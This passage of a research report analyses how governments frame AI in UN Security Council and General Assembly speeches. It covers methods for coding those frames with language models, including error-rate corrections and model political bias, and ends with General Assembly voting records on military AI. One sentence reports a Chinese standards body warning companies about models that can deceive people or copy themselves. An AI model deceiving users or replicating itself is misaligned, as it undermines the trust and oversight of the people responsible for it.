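| Pakistan | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Sierra Leone | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Total (share of all marks) | 9 (19%) | 19 (40%) | 7 (15%) | 12 (26%) |

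Governments most often frame AI in terms of development, even in the Security Council. Russia's representative quoted an estimate that AI could add $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030. Britain's deputy prime minister, David Lammy, said AI could make electricity systems far less wasteful.

South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, who chaired the meeting, used the catastrophic-risk frame most. Like Geoffrey Hinton, he compared AI to a tiger cub, which might become "a predator that devours us" or a companion like the cartoon tiger in *K-pop Demon Hunters*. Lammy warned of "ultra novel chemical and biological weapons". Russia's representative said that a race to develop a technology nobody yet understands could "pose an existential risk to humanity's future". Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, wanted governments to talk about AI and nuclear weapons to reduce the chance of miscalculation.

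On equity, Lee feared a "silicon curtain" between countries, and Asif said that developing countries need "capacity, access, and voice". Sierra Leone's foreign minister, Musa Timothy Kabba, objected to a few countries and companies "wielding such immense power over the rest of the world". His remark counts under both equity and sovereignty because he objected to both concentrated power and outside control.

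The United States, which leads the AI industry, delivered the most forceful passage on sovereignty. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control", and credited progress partly to "the independence and sovereignty of nations". Trump also used the sovereignty frame in the 2026 General Debate. Kratsios mentioned "social equity" and "so-called existential risk", but only to say that fixating on such things endangers progress, so neither is marked as a frame.

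Russia also used the sovereignty frame, but against a different target. Its representative complained of a "clear and unnatural overrepresentation of Western states" in the Council, which might impose self-serving rules on everyone else. Russia accepted that the UN as a whole could coordinate work on AI. The two governments therefore use the same frame and both dislike outside control, but they would disagree about who should write the rules.

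Both held the same position a year later. At the September 2026 briefing, Kratsios said that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation. Russia's deputy representative said that each state should decide its own controls on AI, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. This repetition makes it less likely that the 2025 scores reflect one speechwriter's choices.

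### Where a second coder might differ

China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, condemned "erecting high fences around a small yard", a reference to American limits on technology exports. The table lists this under equity because Ma immediately went on to discuss the divide between North and South. A second coder could reasonably read the remark as a complaint about foreign coercion and code it as sovereignty.

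Kabba opened by recalling that ships had carried Africans into slavery and that gunpowder had "decimated" them. The passage doesn't describe any harm from AI, so it has no mark in the table. But Kabba was clearly inviting the audience to draw a parallel with AI, and a coder who drew one might mark catastrophic risk, sovereignty, equity, or all three.

Kratsios also offered to help allies build "their own sovereign AI ecosystems with secure American technology". This offer has no sovereignty mark in the table because Kratsios was promoting the technology, not warning about it. Someone worried about dependence on American suppliers might mark it anyway.

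The broad reading of catastrophic risk would change the counts most. Including every demand for human control over weapons would add five passages, from France, Pakistan and Sierra Leone, and bring catastrophic risk to 14 marks, more than the 12 for equity.

Britain and France have only two marks each, too few for their percentages to mean much. Their speeches were largely about disinformation, cyberattacks and better tools for peacekeepers, none of which fits the four frames. Six of the eight speakers raised disinformation or fake content. A study of the Council probably needs a fifth code for security threats short of catastrophe, or it will miss much of what delegates discussed.

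### Arias's theory of who securitises

Sabrina Arias (2022) argued in *Who Securitizes?* that institutional power affects which states call a problem a security threat more than their exposure to the problem does. Securitisation theory might instead lead one to expect that the states in most danger would be the keenest to do so. If the UN starts treating an issue as a security matter, the issue moves towards the Security Council, whose members gain control over what happens next, while the other 178 states lose some. States that stand to gain this agenda control should therefore use security language more than states that are merely exposed to the problem.

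Arias tested this on climate change, using a machine-learning model to find security language in all the climate speeches given at the General Assembly's annual meetings from 1970 to 2014. According to Arias's summary for Columbia SIPA, the five permanent members were 5.4 percentage points more likely than other states to present climate change as a security issue. Small island states, some of which may end up under water, were 6.4 points less likely. Security made up just over 15% of the climate debate, so Arias concluded that most governments didn't want the Council to take a large part in climate policy.

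The islands' reluctance makes sense if Council attention has drawbacks. Arias gives the example of HIV/AIDS, which the Council took up in 2000. Attention and funding rose dramatically, but the economic and human-rights sides of the epidemic received less consideration once most developing countries were no longer part of the discussion. Arias adds that the permanent members also worry about seeming to overreach, so they may hold back unless other states support them.

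The percentages are consistent with this account but don't prove the motive. Great powers may bring up security whatever the subject, because they have large armies and alliances to maintain. Comparing their climate speeches with their speeches on other subjects, such as trade or disease, would help separate the two explanations.

Applied to AI, the theory predicts that the permanent members will push the subject into the Council and that the states most exposed to AI's harms will resist. The record of who called meetings supports this weakly. Permanent members called three of the five formal meetings devoted to AI or new technology, although they hold a third of the seats. If every member were equally likely to call such a meeting, a share at least that large would occur by chance about one time in five.

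Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) noted before the debate that members disagreed about what the Council should do on AI. According to the transcript, China and France were the only permanent members that clearly endorsed a Council role. Britain didn't address the question, the United States rejected international control altogether, and Russia said it was hard to see how AI in general fell within the Council's mandate. Seven of the ten elected members called for or endorsed a Council role: Greece, Guyana, Panama, Sierra Leone, Slovenia, Somalia and South Korea. Denmark welcomed the Council's "engagement", which could also count as an endorsement.

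Elected members also gain some control over the agenda during their two-year terms, so a defender of the theory could say it explains part of this result. The non-members are harder to explain. Morocco suggested that the Council consider something like Resolution 1540, which obliges every state to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists. This was among the most far-reaching proposals of the day, though Morocco would have had no vote on it. Fiji, a small island state, also wanted the Council to consider a global system for governing AI in peace and security.

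Russia fits the theory poorly on both climate and AI. It blocked a draft resolution on climate and security in December 2021, arguing that a bigger role for the Council would neglect social and economic development. On AI, it warned of an existential risk but denied that the Council was the place to discuss it. Russia therefore described a grave threat but refused the exceptional authority that should follow under the theory.

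Agenda control is plausibly worth less to a state that already has control by other means. American companies build many of the most capable models, so the United States can influence frontier AI without the Council, and a Council debate mostly gives other governments a chance to comment. France has less of that influence, so it has more to gain from using its permanent seat. At the 2026 briefing, it argued that AI was spreading dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise, which would bring the technology within the Council's remit. But according to *Aware but Unwired*, the permanent members still don't agree enough to create a dedicated AI body or agenda item.

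Arias's test would be hard to repeat on AI for now because the permanent members gave at most 20 General Debate speeches between 2023 and 2026. If the analyst scored whole speeches, recoding one would move the group's average by five points, about as much as the gap Arias found.

### Threats and risks in American documents

Different offices of the same government may also talk about AI and security differently. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) analysed 25 "speech acts" from the United States, covering government documents, statements by scientific and technical groups, and press articles. It labelled the texts with 30 codes and looked at which codes tended to occur together.

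One study distinguishes two ways of treating AI as a security issue. Threat-based securitisation involves an adversary, urgency and exceptional measures. Risk-based securitisation concerns future harms with no clear enemy and leads to precautions such as monitoring and regulation. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI was mostly risk-based. "Regulation" made up 20.3% of the codes assigned to it, and "militarization" 1.6%. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on AI, which advised Congress and the president, "regulation" made up 3.3% and "militarization" 10.7%, and the report mentioned China 696 times.

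The researchers attribute the contrast mainly to the institutions' different mandates. They also consider whether it depends on who was president, since most of the threat-based documents date from Donald Trump's first term, but they call that evidence inconclusive. With 25 texts, it would be hard to separate the two explanations. The study doesn't report inter-coder agreement.

Their distinction is still useful in the Council. Most speakers in 2025 used the language of risk and named no enemy. The exceptions were mainly states that said they were under attack or had recently been fighting. Asif cited drones and missiles used in that year's conflict between India and Pakistan, and concluded that AI makes it easier to start a war and leaves less time to stop one. Poland's president blamed a wave of cyberattacks mainly on Russia. Yemen's vice-president accused the Houthis, an armed group backed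 by Iran, of using AI for propaganda. This pattern fits the older expectation that endangered states securitise better than it fits Arias's. Kratsios's speech fits neither category well because it dealt more with the dangers of regulation than with those of AI.

### What the forum does to the speeches

Security Council meetings encourage speakers to use security language. The formal agenda item in 2025 was the maintenance of international peace and security, and the UN's page for the debate lists among its aims to "consider the potential role of the Security Council". The seven elected members who said that the Council had a role were partly responding to that aim, in a debate chaired by the country that hosted it.

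Climate speeches suggest that this effect can be large. The small islands that mostly avoided security language in Arias's General Assembly data were among the first to push for climate security in the Council in 2007, according to Clingendael's *Small islands states bring climate change to UN Security Council*. An analyst with only the Council's records might have called them leading securitisers. For AI, a warning about weapons is therefore weaker evidence of a government's priorities in the Council than in the General Debate, while talk of development in the Council is stronger evidence because the speaker raised it despite the agenda.

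Speakers also select themselves. Council members nearly always speak, but other states have to ask to, and those that do are likely to care more about AI or about the Council. Five of the 11 non-members that spoke on the first day were European, and Kyrgyzstan's president mentioned that the country was running for a Council seat. Support for Council action from Morocco and Fiji is therefore evidence of their own views, but not of the views of states that didn't speak. Council membership also changes, with five of the ten elected seats turning over every January, so a shift between the 2025 and 2026 debates could come from new members rather than new opinions.

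One way to avoid both problems is to compare each government's speeches in the two forums. Most of the states in the 2025 debate also addressed the General Assembly the same week, so a researcher could code both speeches and measure how the frames differ. The American speeches show that the difference needn't go in the expected direction. Trump promised in the Assembly to use AI against biological weapons, but Kratsios didn't mention them the next day in the Council, where one would expect more talk of such dangers.

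## Coding frames by hand and by language model

Marking the frames in eight Security Council speeches by hand takes a few hours. Coding national AI strategies takes much longer, because at least 86 countries have published one and a single strategy may run to dozens of pages. A researcher comparing that many governments has to read fewer texts, use simpler codes or have a language model do the first reading. Three recent studies each took a different one of these approaches.

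### Three studies and what they counted

In *How Governments Frame Artificial Intelligence*, Zhumadilov used language models to extract frames from every available national AI strategy published between 2017 and 2026. The study uses Entman's four-part definition of a frame but no preset list of frames, so the categories come from the documents. Most strategies combine several frames, and the most common pattern emphasises building capacity. Frames about sovereignty and foreign dependence are concentrated among lower-income and middle-power states. These are preliminary results from a conference abstract, which mentions "comprehensive human validation" but gives no error rates.

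*Intelligent Cause Prioritisation* relied on human readers for its main corpus, 35 speeches, press releases and statements that ten African governments and the African Union issued between 2023 and 2026. The researchers considered topic models but decided the texts were too few and too varied in genre, length and language to give stable results, so they read each document in full and rated its emphasis on development and on safety. That was probably the right decision for 35 texts, but they report no agreement score, so it's unclear whether another reader would have given the same ratings.

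In *Framing AI at the UN*, Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło (2026) used simpler codes. They collected 794 Chinese-language speeches by China's diplomats at the UN and marked segments on seven themes, one of which was AI. Despite the paper's title, these themes are topics rather than frames. In a segment on AI and development, a diplomat might praise AI's effect on growth or complain that poor countries can't get it.

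| Study | Texts | Coding | Validation | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhumadilov | AI strategies of 86 countries, 2017–2026 | Frames extracted by language models | Human checks, no error rates given | Sovereignty frames concentrated among lower-income and middle-power states |
| *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation* | 35 African statements, 2023–2026, plus strategies | Ratings by human readers | No agreement score | Development framing everywhere, uneven attention to safety |
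| Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło | 794 Chinese UN speeches, 2024–2025 | Seven themes marked in the program MAXQDA | No agreement score | AI linked most often with development, then governance |

Only 322 of the 8,451 coded segments in the Chinese speeches, or 3.8%, are about AI. Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło put AI's link with development at 40%, meaning that development accounts for 165 of the 412 times that AI shared a segment with another theme. This percentage is easy to misread as a salience score. Development could appear in as many as 51% of the 322 AI segments.

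The researchers coded everything in the speeches, so their counts show whether China treats AI differently from its other subjects. Excluding the AI code itself, development makes up 34% of all codes and 40% of those that occur alongside AI, a small difference. Governance rises from 8% to 29%, and security falls from 24% to 13%. China's diplomats talk about development whatever the subject, so their AI passages stand out for their attention to governance.

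The counts understate China's complaints about the West. AI and "hegemony and the West" appear in the same segment only seven times, yet the study quotes several attacks on "small circles" of countries that write rules for everyone else. These passages don't name an opponent, but a coder looking for equity or sovereignty frames would probably mark many of them.

*Intelligent Cause Prioritisation*, the African study, found that technological dependency gets little attention in either strategies or statements, which seems to conflict with Zhumadilov. Both could be right, because a frame can be concentrated among lower-income states and still take up little space in each of their strategies. The categories also differ. The African study treats dependency as a safety risk, alongside the erosion of democracy and the dangers of frontier AI. It lists Kenya's worries about "data colonialism" separately,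 as a governance challenge, although a coder using the four-frame rules might well count them as sovereignty.

### What changes when the text is a domestic strategy

Governments write national strategies to tell ministries, companies and voters what they plan to do, so these documents naturally focus on skills, data centres and growth. When governments address each other in speeches, they usually ask for something, such as money, restraint or a say in decisions. They therefore have less reason to complain in a strategy about who writes the international rules, and an analyst who relied on strategies alone could easily underestimate the equity frame.

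Strategies are long, so their frame shares are much more stable than those from two sentences in a General Debate speech. But governments rarely revise strategies. A corpus that starts in 2017 includes documents written years before ChatGPT, and if poorer countries tended to publish later, some of the apparent effect of income could be an effect of publication date.

*Intelligent Cause Prioritisation* rated strategies and public statements separately, and nine countries have ratings for both. The safety rating is lower for statements than for strategies in four countries (Ethiopia, Ghana, Nigeria and Rwanda), the same in four, and higher only in South Africa. Ethiopia's rating drops the most, from medium-high to low. Its prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, said in 2026, "Our slumber worries me more than AI". A strategy is long enough to include a chapter on risk, which a leader can leave out of a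 speech. The researchers warn that strategies tend to promise more than governments can carry out, so a higher rating doesn't necessarily reflect more sincere concern. The statements were not limited to international forums, so the comparison is between types of text more than between audiences.

China's framing of AI at home differs more clearly from its framing abroad. Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło note that its UN speeches leave out surveillance and data governance. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) quotes a Chinese standards body's rules for companies that offer generative AI. The standards body lists incitement to subvert state power among the main risks and tells companies to be careful with models that can deceive people or copy themselves. Neither subject fits China's description of AI at the UN as a "development equaliser".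 But Wasil and Durgin searched specifically for statements about extreme risk, so their collection can't show how common such warnings are in China.

Domestic debate can also focus more on defence than diplomatic speeches do. *When Politicians Talk AI*, a study of parliamentary debates, found that American legislators emphasised defence, while Singapore's linked AI to innovation and jobs. Yet the American speech to the Security Council in September 2025 used the development frame more than any other frame.

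### From codebook to passage labels

*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) describes how to code texts with a language model. The researcher first turns the codebook into a prompt. The prompt has a fixed part that explains the task, defines the codes and specifies the answer format, followed by the passage to be coded. For the four frames, the prompt should ask for a separate yes or no on each, since a passage can use several, and it should include the rules on what not to mark.

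The software then sends the passages to the model one at a time and stores the labels. Fang and colleagues recommend setting the model's "temperature" low to reduce random variation between runs. They also advise recording the exact model version, since companies sometimes change a model without announcing it.

People also code a sample of the passages that the model codes. Their labels are the standard for judging the model, so the researcher should keep these passages out of the prompt's examples. If the human coders often disagree about what counts as equity, the researcher shouldn't expect the model to agree with them almost perfectly. Fang and colleagues suggest deciding in advance how much agreement the research question requires, which makes it harder to settle for whatever the model achieves.

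The researcher divides the human-coded sample into three parts, using 10–20% to experiment with wording, 40–60% to choose between finished prompts, and the remaining 20–30% only once, to measure the chosen prompt's error. The separation matters because ten equally good prompts will, by chance, get slightly different scores on any 100 passages. A researcher who picks the highest-scoring prompt and reports that same score will therefore exaggerate the model's accuracy.

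The final test gives two error rates for each frame. The false-positive rate is the share of passages without the frame that the model marks as having it, and the false-negative rate is the share of passages with the frame that the model misses.

### How a 10% error rate nearly triples a rare frame

Suppose a corpus has 1,000 passages on AI, and 50 of them (5%) use the catastrophic-risk frame. The model finds all 50, but it also marks 10% of the other 950.

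| | Frame present | Frame absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model marks the frame | 50 | 95 | 145 |
| Model does not mark it | 0 | 855 | 855 |

The measured salience is 14.5%, almost three times the true figure, and about two-thirds of the marked passages are false positives. Yet the model labelled 905 of the 1,000 passages correctly, so a paper could truthfully report an accuracy of 90.5%. The same error rate has little effect on the measured salience of a common frame. If 60% of passages used the development frame, the measured salience would be 64%.

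An analyst who knows the error rates can reverse the calculation. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard formula, which dates from 1978 and can be written as:

true share = (measured share − false-positive rate) / (1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate)

Here that is (0.145 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10 − 0) = 0.05, which recovers the original 5%.

In practice the analyst has only an estimate of the error rates. Suppose the model wrongly marked ten passages in a test on 100 that lacked the frame. The actual false-positive rate could plausibly be from about 4% to 16%. At 4%, the corrected salience is 11%, and at 16% it is below zero. With 1,000 such passages, the range for the corrected figure narrows to roughly 3–7%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) makes the same point about content moderation,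 where the researchers spend most of their checking budget on material that breaks no rule. A study of catastrophic risk in diplomacy likewise needs people to read many passages that are unrelated to catastrophe.

The formula also assumes that the error rates are the same throughout the corpus. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the formula to GPT-5.4's judgements of whether two comments from reviewers of scientific papers were similar. The test set contained no pairs in which people had written both comments, so the researchers had to assume that the error rates were the same for such pairs, an assumption they call "plausible but untested".

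The assumption that the model's error rate is the same for every country could be the weakest part of the method when comparing countries. Suppose two countries each use the catastrophic-risk frame in 5% of passages, and the model's false-positive rate is 10% for the first and 2% for the second. The model will report the frame in 14.5% and 6.9% of passages. If the analyst corrects both figures with the average false-positive rate of 6%, the results are about 9% and 1%, a gap of 8 percentage points between countries that use the frame equally often. Zhumadilov's finding about lower-income states would be more convincing with separate error rates for richer and poorer countries.

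Other methods correct the final estimate directly. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) summarises one of them, prediction-powered inference, in which the analyst measures the average gap between model and human labels in a sample and subtracts it from the model's estimate for the whole corpus. If the model marks 29 of 200 randomly chosen passages (14.5%) and people mark 10 (5%), the gap is 9.5 percentage points. If the model also marks 14.5% of the corpus, the corrected estimate is 5%. According to the paper, such corrections are more precise when the analyst keeps the model's probability for each label instead of only the most likely label.

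If a frame is rare, someone can also read every passage the model marked. In the example, reading 145 passages would remove all 95 mistakes. Real models also miss some passages that use the frame, so the reader would need to check a sample of the unmarked ones.

### How often the conclusions come out wrong

Errors in labels matter mainly if they change a study's conclusions. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often that happens. They had 18 language models redo 37 coding tasks from published social science. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones, with both the human labels and the models' labels. Even with the best models, about 31% of the conclusions differed from those based on human labels. The risk of a different conclusion ranged from 5% for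 detecting humour to over 65% for some attempts to classify frames or ideology.

Prompt wording made little difference, explaining less than 1% of the variation in the risk of error. The model's accuracy explained about 8%, and the nature of the task explained 21%. Errors were most common when a result was close to the threshold of statistical significance. Being able to choose the model and prompt also gave researchers a lot of freedom over the result. For 94% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one.

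The study tested models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, which are far weaker than today's, so current error rates are probably lower. But the researchers removed texts on which the human coders disagreed. Diplomatic speeches contain many passages of this kind, so coding their frames is harder than this test was.

Baumann and colleagues found that using 100 human labels alone kept false discoveries to around 10%, compared with 30–40% when researchers mixed human and model labels without a correction. Corrections reduced false discoveries but made analysts miss many more real differences. These results are a good reason to code the General Debate by hand. The 128 speeches that mentioned AI in 2026 probably contain a few hundred passages on it, which two people could code in about a week. Language models are more useful for long strategies or decades of speeches.

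A yes-or-no label also ignores intensity. Benjamin Netanyahu's warning about machines that control humans would count the same as a passing reference to serious risks. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (Licht, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of scoring texts on a continuous scale, using material such as campaign advertisements that people had ranked for negativity. When the researchers asked language models for a score from 1 to 9, the answers bunched on a few numbers, and one model gave most of the advertisements either a 1 or an 8.

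Asking the model which of two texts is more negative worked better. A statistical model then turns many such comparisons into a score for each text, much as chess ratings are calculated from games. Asking for a number and averaging the possible answers, weighted by the model's probabilities, worked better still. If the model gives a 60% probability to 6, 30% to 7 and 10% to 8, the score is 6.5. Smaller models trained on as few as 1,000 human comparisons could match or beat both methods. A project on alarm about AI could collect that many comparisons, though it would need to show that coders agree on which of two speeches expresses more alarm.

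### Whether a model's own leanings distort its coding

Different error rates for two identical countries, as in the example, are most worrying if the errors correlate with politics. In *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) gave four models the texts of 5,555 General Assembly resolutions and asked each to support, oppose or abstain based on the content alone, without representing any country. GPT-5 supported 97.3% of them, Gemini 88.5%, Claude Sonnet 77.8% and DeepSeek 37.8%. On the 2,104 resolutions that the United States had opposed and both China and Russia had supported, the American GPT-5 supported 96.1% and the Chinese DeepSeek 36.1%.

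The Assembly had adopted every resolution on the list, and many combine a popular aim, such as ending hunger, with provisions that some governments dispute, so these figures don't show that GPT-5 is loyal to Beijing. Mexico voted for 92.6% of the resolutions it voted on. Chupilkin also used one English prompt and collected one answer per resolution, so different wording might give different results. Still, switching models changed the support rate by almost 60 points, and Chupilkin warns that a coding project whose conclusion depends on the choice of model may be measuring the model.

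A model that supports nearly everything the UN adopts might still distinguish equity from sovereignty well, because judging a resolution is a different task from describing it. Weidmann, Faulborn and García (2025) tested a task closer to coding frames in *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes*. They gave two models the questions that V-Dem, a project that measures democracy, asks its country experts. GPT-4o rated about 80% of countries as less democratic than the experts did, and Llama 3.1 rated 97% as more democratic. The gaps were widest for countries on which the experts disagreed, which tended to be poorer and less democratic. If the same held for frames, the models would be least reliable for many of the states in Zhumadilov's main finding.

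V-Dem's questions make a model rely on what it has learned about a country, whereas a frame coder gives it the passage to read. That should reduce the problem but probably doesn't remove it, because a model may read the same words differently depending on who said them. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues, 2025) found that models shown conflicting national accounts of historical events favoured some countries' versions. Swapping the country labels affected the models' judgements, and simple instructions to avoid bias had little effect.

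Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, trace such preferences to post-training, the stage at which developers shape a model's behaviour after its initial training on a large body of text. They asked models which country had acted more justifiably in invented disputes. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was neutral about China before post-training and favoured it at odds of about 18 to 1 afterwards. Models from six of seven developers shifted in the direction associated with the developer's country or region. This seems to contradict Chupilkin, whose models did not follow their home governments, but those models were much larger and judged a UN text instead of choosing a side in a border clash. For a coding project, it is safest to assume that nobody can predict the bias from the developer's nationality, and to measure it on the coding task itself.

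A simple way to test whether a model's coding depends on who is speaking is to have it code every passage as written, then with the country names removed, and then with the names swapped. The hand coding did not count Michael Kratsios's offer of "sovereign AI ecosystems" built with American technology as a sovereignty frame. If a model leaves that sentence unmarked but marks it once "American" becomes "Chinese", its coding depends on the speaker's country. Removing names won't always hide who is speaking. Liang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLMs for Political Science*, had models write statements as particular Security Council members, and a model that can imitate a state's speeches can probably recognise them too.

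Another safeguard is a panel of models. Averaging GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 reduced the gap with V-Dem's experts to about 0.1 points, but only because the two erred in opposite directions. Gara (2026), in *The Model as One Rater Among Several*, had nine models from eight developers place Middle Eastern and North African parties on scales from −10 to +10. The models agreed closely, scoring 0.86–0.87 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement. Written definitions of the scales brought raters closer together, which is a reason to put the full codebook in the prompt.

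As Gara stresses, this agreement shows only that the panel is reliable. Models trained on similar text could make the same mistake, and comparing them with each other would not reveal it. In an early trial, basing the scores on cited documents changed one model's placements more than switching to another model did. Gara has not yet validated the scores against human ratings but plans to add human raters.

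People and models can also divide the work. Maerz and Weidmann, in *Improving V-Dem Coding Transparency with Large Language Models (LLMs)*, propose that models supply background information with references, which V-Dem's experts then verify. A frame-coding project could similarly have the model quote the words that justify each mark, so that a person can quickly accept or reject the mark. That person might defer to the model too readily, so some human coders should work without seeing its answers.

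### Errors from translation

Language can distort the results even if the coder has no political leanings, first by limiting which texts get into the corpus. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation* left out some material because of language and translation constraints, so its 35 statements may overrepresent governments that publish in English. Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło avoided translation by coding in Chinese, but that makes their results harder to compare with studies of the English-language General Debate corpus.

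Translators' choices also affect the codes. Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both "safety" and "security". A translator has to pick one, and a reader may then see either a technical precaution or a military matter. Wasil and Durgin used existing English translations when available and otherwise translated the Chinese themselves, so the same term could appear in two forms in their collection. Rules based on meaning are less vulnerable to this than keyword counts, but a coder who sees only the translation can't recover the ambiguity of the original.

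A language model may also respond differently to the same content in different languages. In Bladon and Bent's study, the French model Mistral favoured France when asked in French but not in English. Mistral often gave neither of the permitted answers in English, so the size of the shift is uncertain. Five of the seven models were more favourable to China when asked in Chinese, but that is too few models to establish a general pattern. The researchers used another language model to translate the scenarios, so the translations could explain some of the changes.

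A researcher can separate these explanations using the Security Council's verbatim records, which the UN publishes in six languages. The researcher could give the Chinese and English versions of the same passages to bilingual coders and to a model. If the coders mark different frames in the two versions, the translation has changed the meaning. If the coders mark the same frames in both versions but the model does not, the fault is in the model, and the researcher needs a separate error rate for each language.

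## Votes on military AI and the ideal-point model

Recorded votes don't require human coders, so two researchers who download the record will get the same data. But the General Assembly has held very few recorded votes on AI, and in most of them nearly every state voted yes.

### The votes from 2023 to 2026

The Assembly has voted on three kinds of resolution on military AI. Austria leads one on autonomous weapons, which find and attack targets without a person choosing each one. The Netherlands and South Korea wrote a broader one on AI in the military domain. A third, introduced in 2025, covers AI in the systems used to command nuclear weapons. States vote on each draft in the First Committee in the autumn and again in the plenary, usually in December. The table gives yes votes, no votes and abstentions, in that order.

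| Subject | Year | First Committee | Plenary | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | 78/241 |
| Autonomous weapons | 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | 79/62 |
| Autonomous weapons | 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | 80/57 |
| Autonomous weapons | 2026 | 163 yes votes | – | – |
| AI in the military domain | 2024 | 165–2–6 | 159–2–5 | 79/239 |
| AI in the military domain | 2025 | 163–5–5 | 167–5–5 | 80/58 |
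| AI in nuclear command | 2025 | 115–8–44 | 118–9–44 | Draft L.56 |

The 2025 counts come from two United Nations documents, *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025) and *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The 2024 counts come from Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2024* (2024). The 2026 figure comes from the headline of Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

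Mixing committee and plenary votes can create false trends. Yes votes on the autonomous weapons text fell from 164 in committee to 152 in plenary within two months of 2023, mostly because fewer delegations voted in December. *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* compares the 2024 plenary total of 166 with the 152 from 2023. But 17 more states took part in 2024, and the yes share slipped from 91.0% to 90.2%.

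Secondary accounts often confuse the committee vote with the General Assembly vote. *Large majority against killer robots* (2023) reports the committee's vote as the General Assembly's. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, gives the 2025 committee vote on military AI as 166–5–5, while the UN's own list has 163 votes in favor. UN records also need checking. The library entry for the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) names Russia as an additional sponsor, although Russia voted against the resolution. This is presumably a clerical error, but a program that collected sponsors from the library would copy it.

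### Why the United States changed its vote

The United States voted for the military AI resolution in 2024, under President Biden, and against it in 2025, under President Trump. Klare reports that the US delegation said the new text risked "creating a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control". Michael Kratsios had told the Security Council much the same six weeks earlier.

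The text had also changed. According to an automatic transcript, UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025), the Dutch delegate told the committee that the main addition was three days of informal exchanges in Geneva. The UN Secretariat put the cost at about $78,000. The exchanges took place in June 2026 and are described in Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026).

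The new meeting can't explain the whole change. When the committee voted on single paragraphs, the United States opposed the one that convened the exchanges, but it was also the only state to oppose the first operative paragraph, which concerns how international law applies to military AI. In 2024 no state had voted against the first operative paragraph.

The United States had also become more hostile to UN resolutions in general. In the same session it was the only state to vote against the committee's text on the nuclear test ban treaty, although no state had opposed the text a year before. According to Reaching Critical Will, it also asked for a vote on the Disarmament Commission's report, although the committee had adopted the previous report without one. The change of government therefore probably matters more than the change of wording. However, the US delegation did support the fourth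 operative paragraph of the military AI draft, which Russia described as promoting talks in smaller formats outside the UN. Such talks would suit a government whose main objection is to UN control.

Russia voted no in both years for a different reason. Its delegate complained that the draft promoted "an exclusively Western approach" and exaggerated the risks of military AI, and said that AI could make weapons less prone to error. Six weeks earlier, in the Security Council, Russia had warned of an existential risk from the race to develop AI. Iran abstained, saying that a few countries must not monopolise new technologies, which is an equity frame. Belarus also abstained because it thought the draft lacked clear definitions and that existing UN bodies should handle the subject. A vote count would show two noes and two abstentions but not the four countries' different complaints.

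A yes vote can also hide disagreement. India (2025) voted for the resolution but abstained on two paragraphs about international law, because it does not accept that human rights law creates obligations in armed conflict.

### Agreement scores for four powers

The simplest way to compare two states is to calculate how often they vote the same way. The second column below does this for the three plenary votes of 2025. The committee also held 25 votes that year on single paragraphs of the military AI and autonomous weapons drafts. The third column uses 20 of these, the first 13 on military AI and the first seven on autonomous weapons.

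| Pair | Three whole texts | 20 paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| United States and Russia | 100% | 35% |
| United States and United Kingdom | 33% | 35% |
| United Kingdom and China | 33% | 65% |
| United Kingdom and Russia | 33% | 0% |
| China and Russia | 0% | 20% |
| United States and China | 0% | 5% |

The United States and Russia voted no on all three texts. Britain voted yes on autonomous weapons and military AI but no on nuclear command. China abstained on autonomous weapons, voted yes on military AI and was not among the nine states that voted no on nuclear command.

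Judged by votes on whole texts, the United States and Russia look identical, and China and Russia look like complete opponents. The votes on individual paragraphs give a more believable picture. On the autonomous weapons draft, the United States agreed with Britain on six of the seven paragraphs and with Russia on one, then joined Russia in voting against the whole draft.

Agreement scores depend on what comes to a vote, a basic weakness that more data doesn't remove. The American and British delegations agreed on 86% of the autonomous weapons paragraphs but only 8% of the military AI ones, so their overall score of 35% depends on how many paragraphs of each draft came to a vote. The United States, Israel, Iran and Russia requested the votes on the military AI draft, so its opponents largely decided what data researchers would have.

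The treatment of abstentions is another arbitrary choice. The scores above count an abstention paired with a no as full disagreement. A common alternative gives half credit when one state abstains and the other votes yes or no. Under that rule, the American score on the 20 paragraphs rises to 63% with Russia and 48% with Britain, whereas the two were tied under the first rule.

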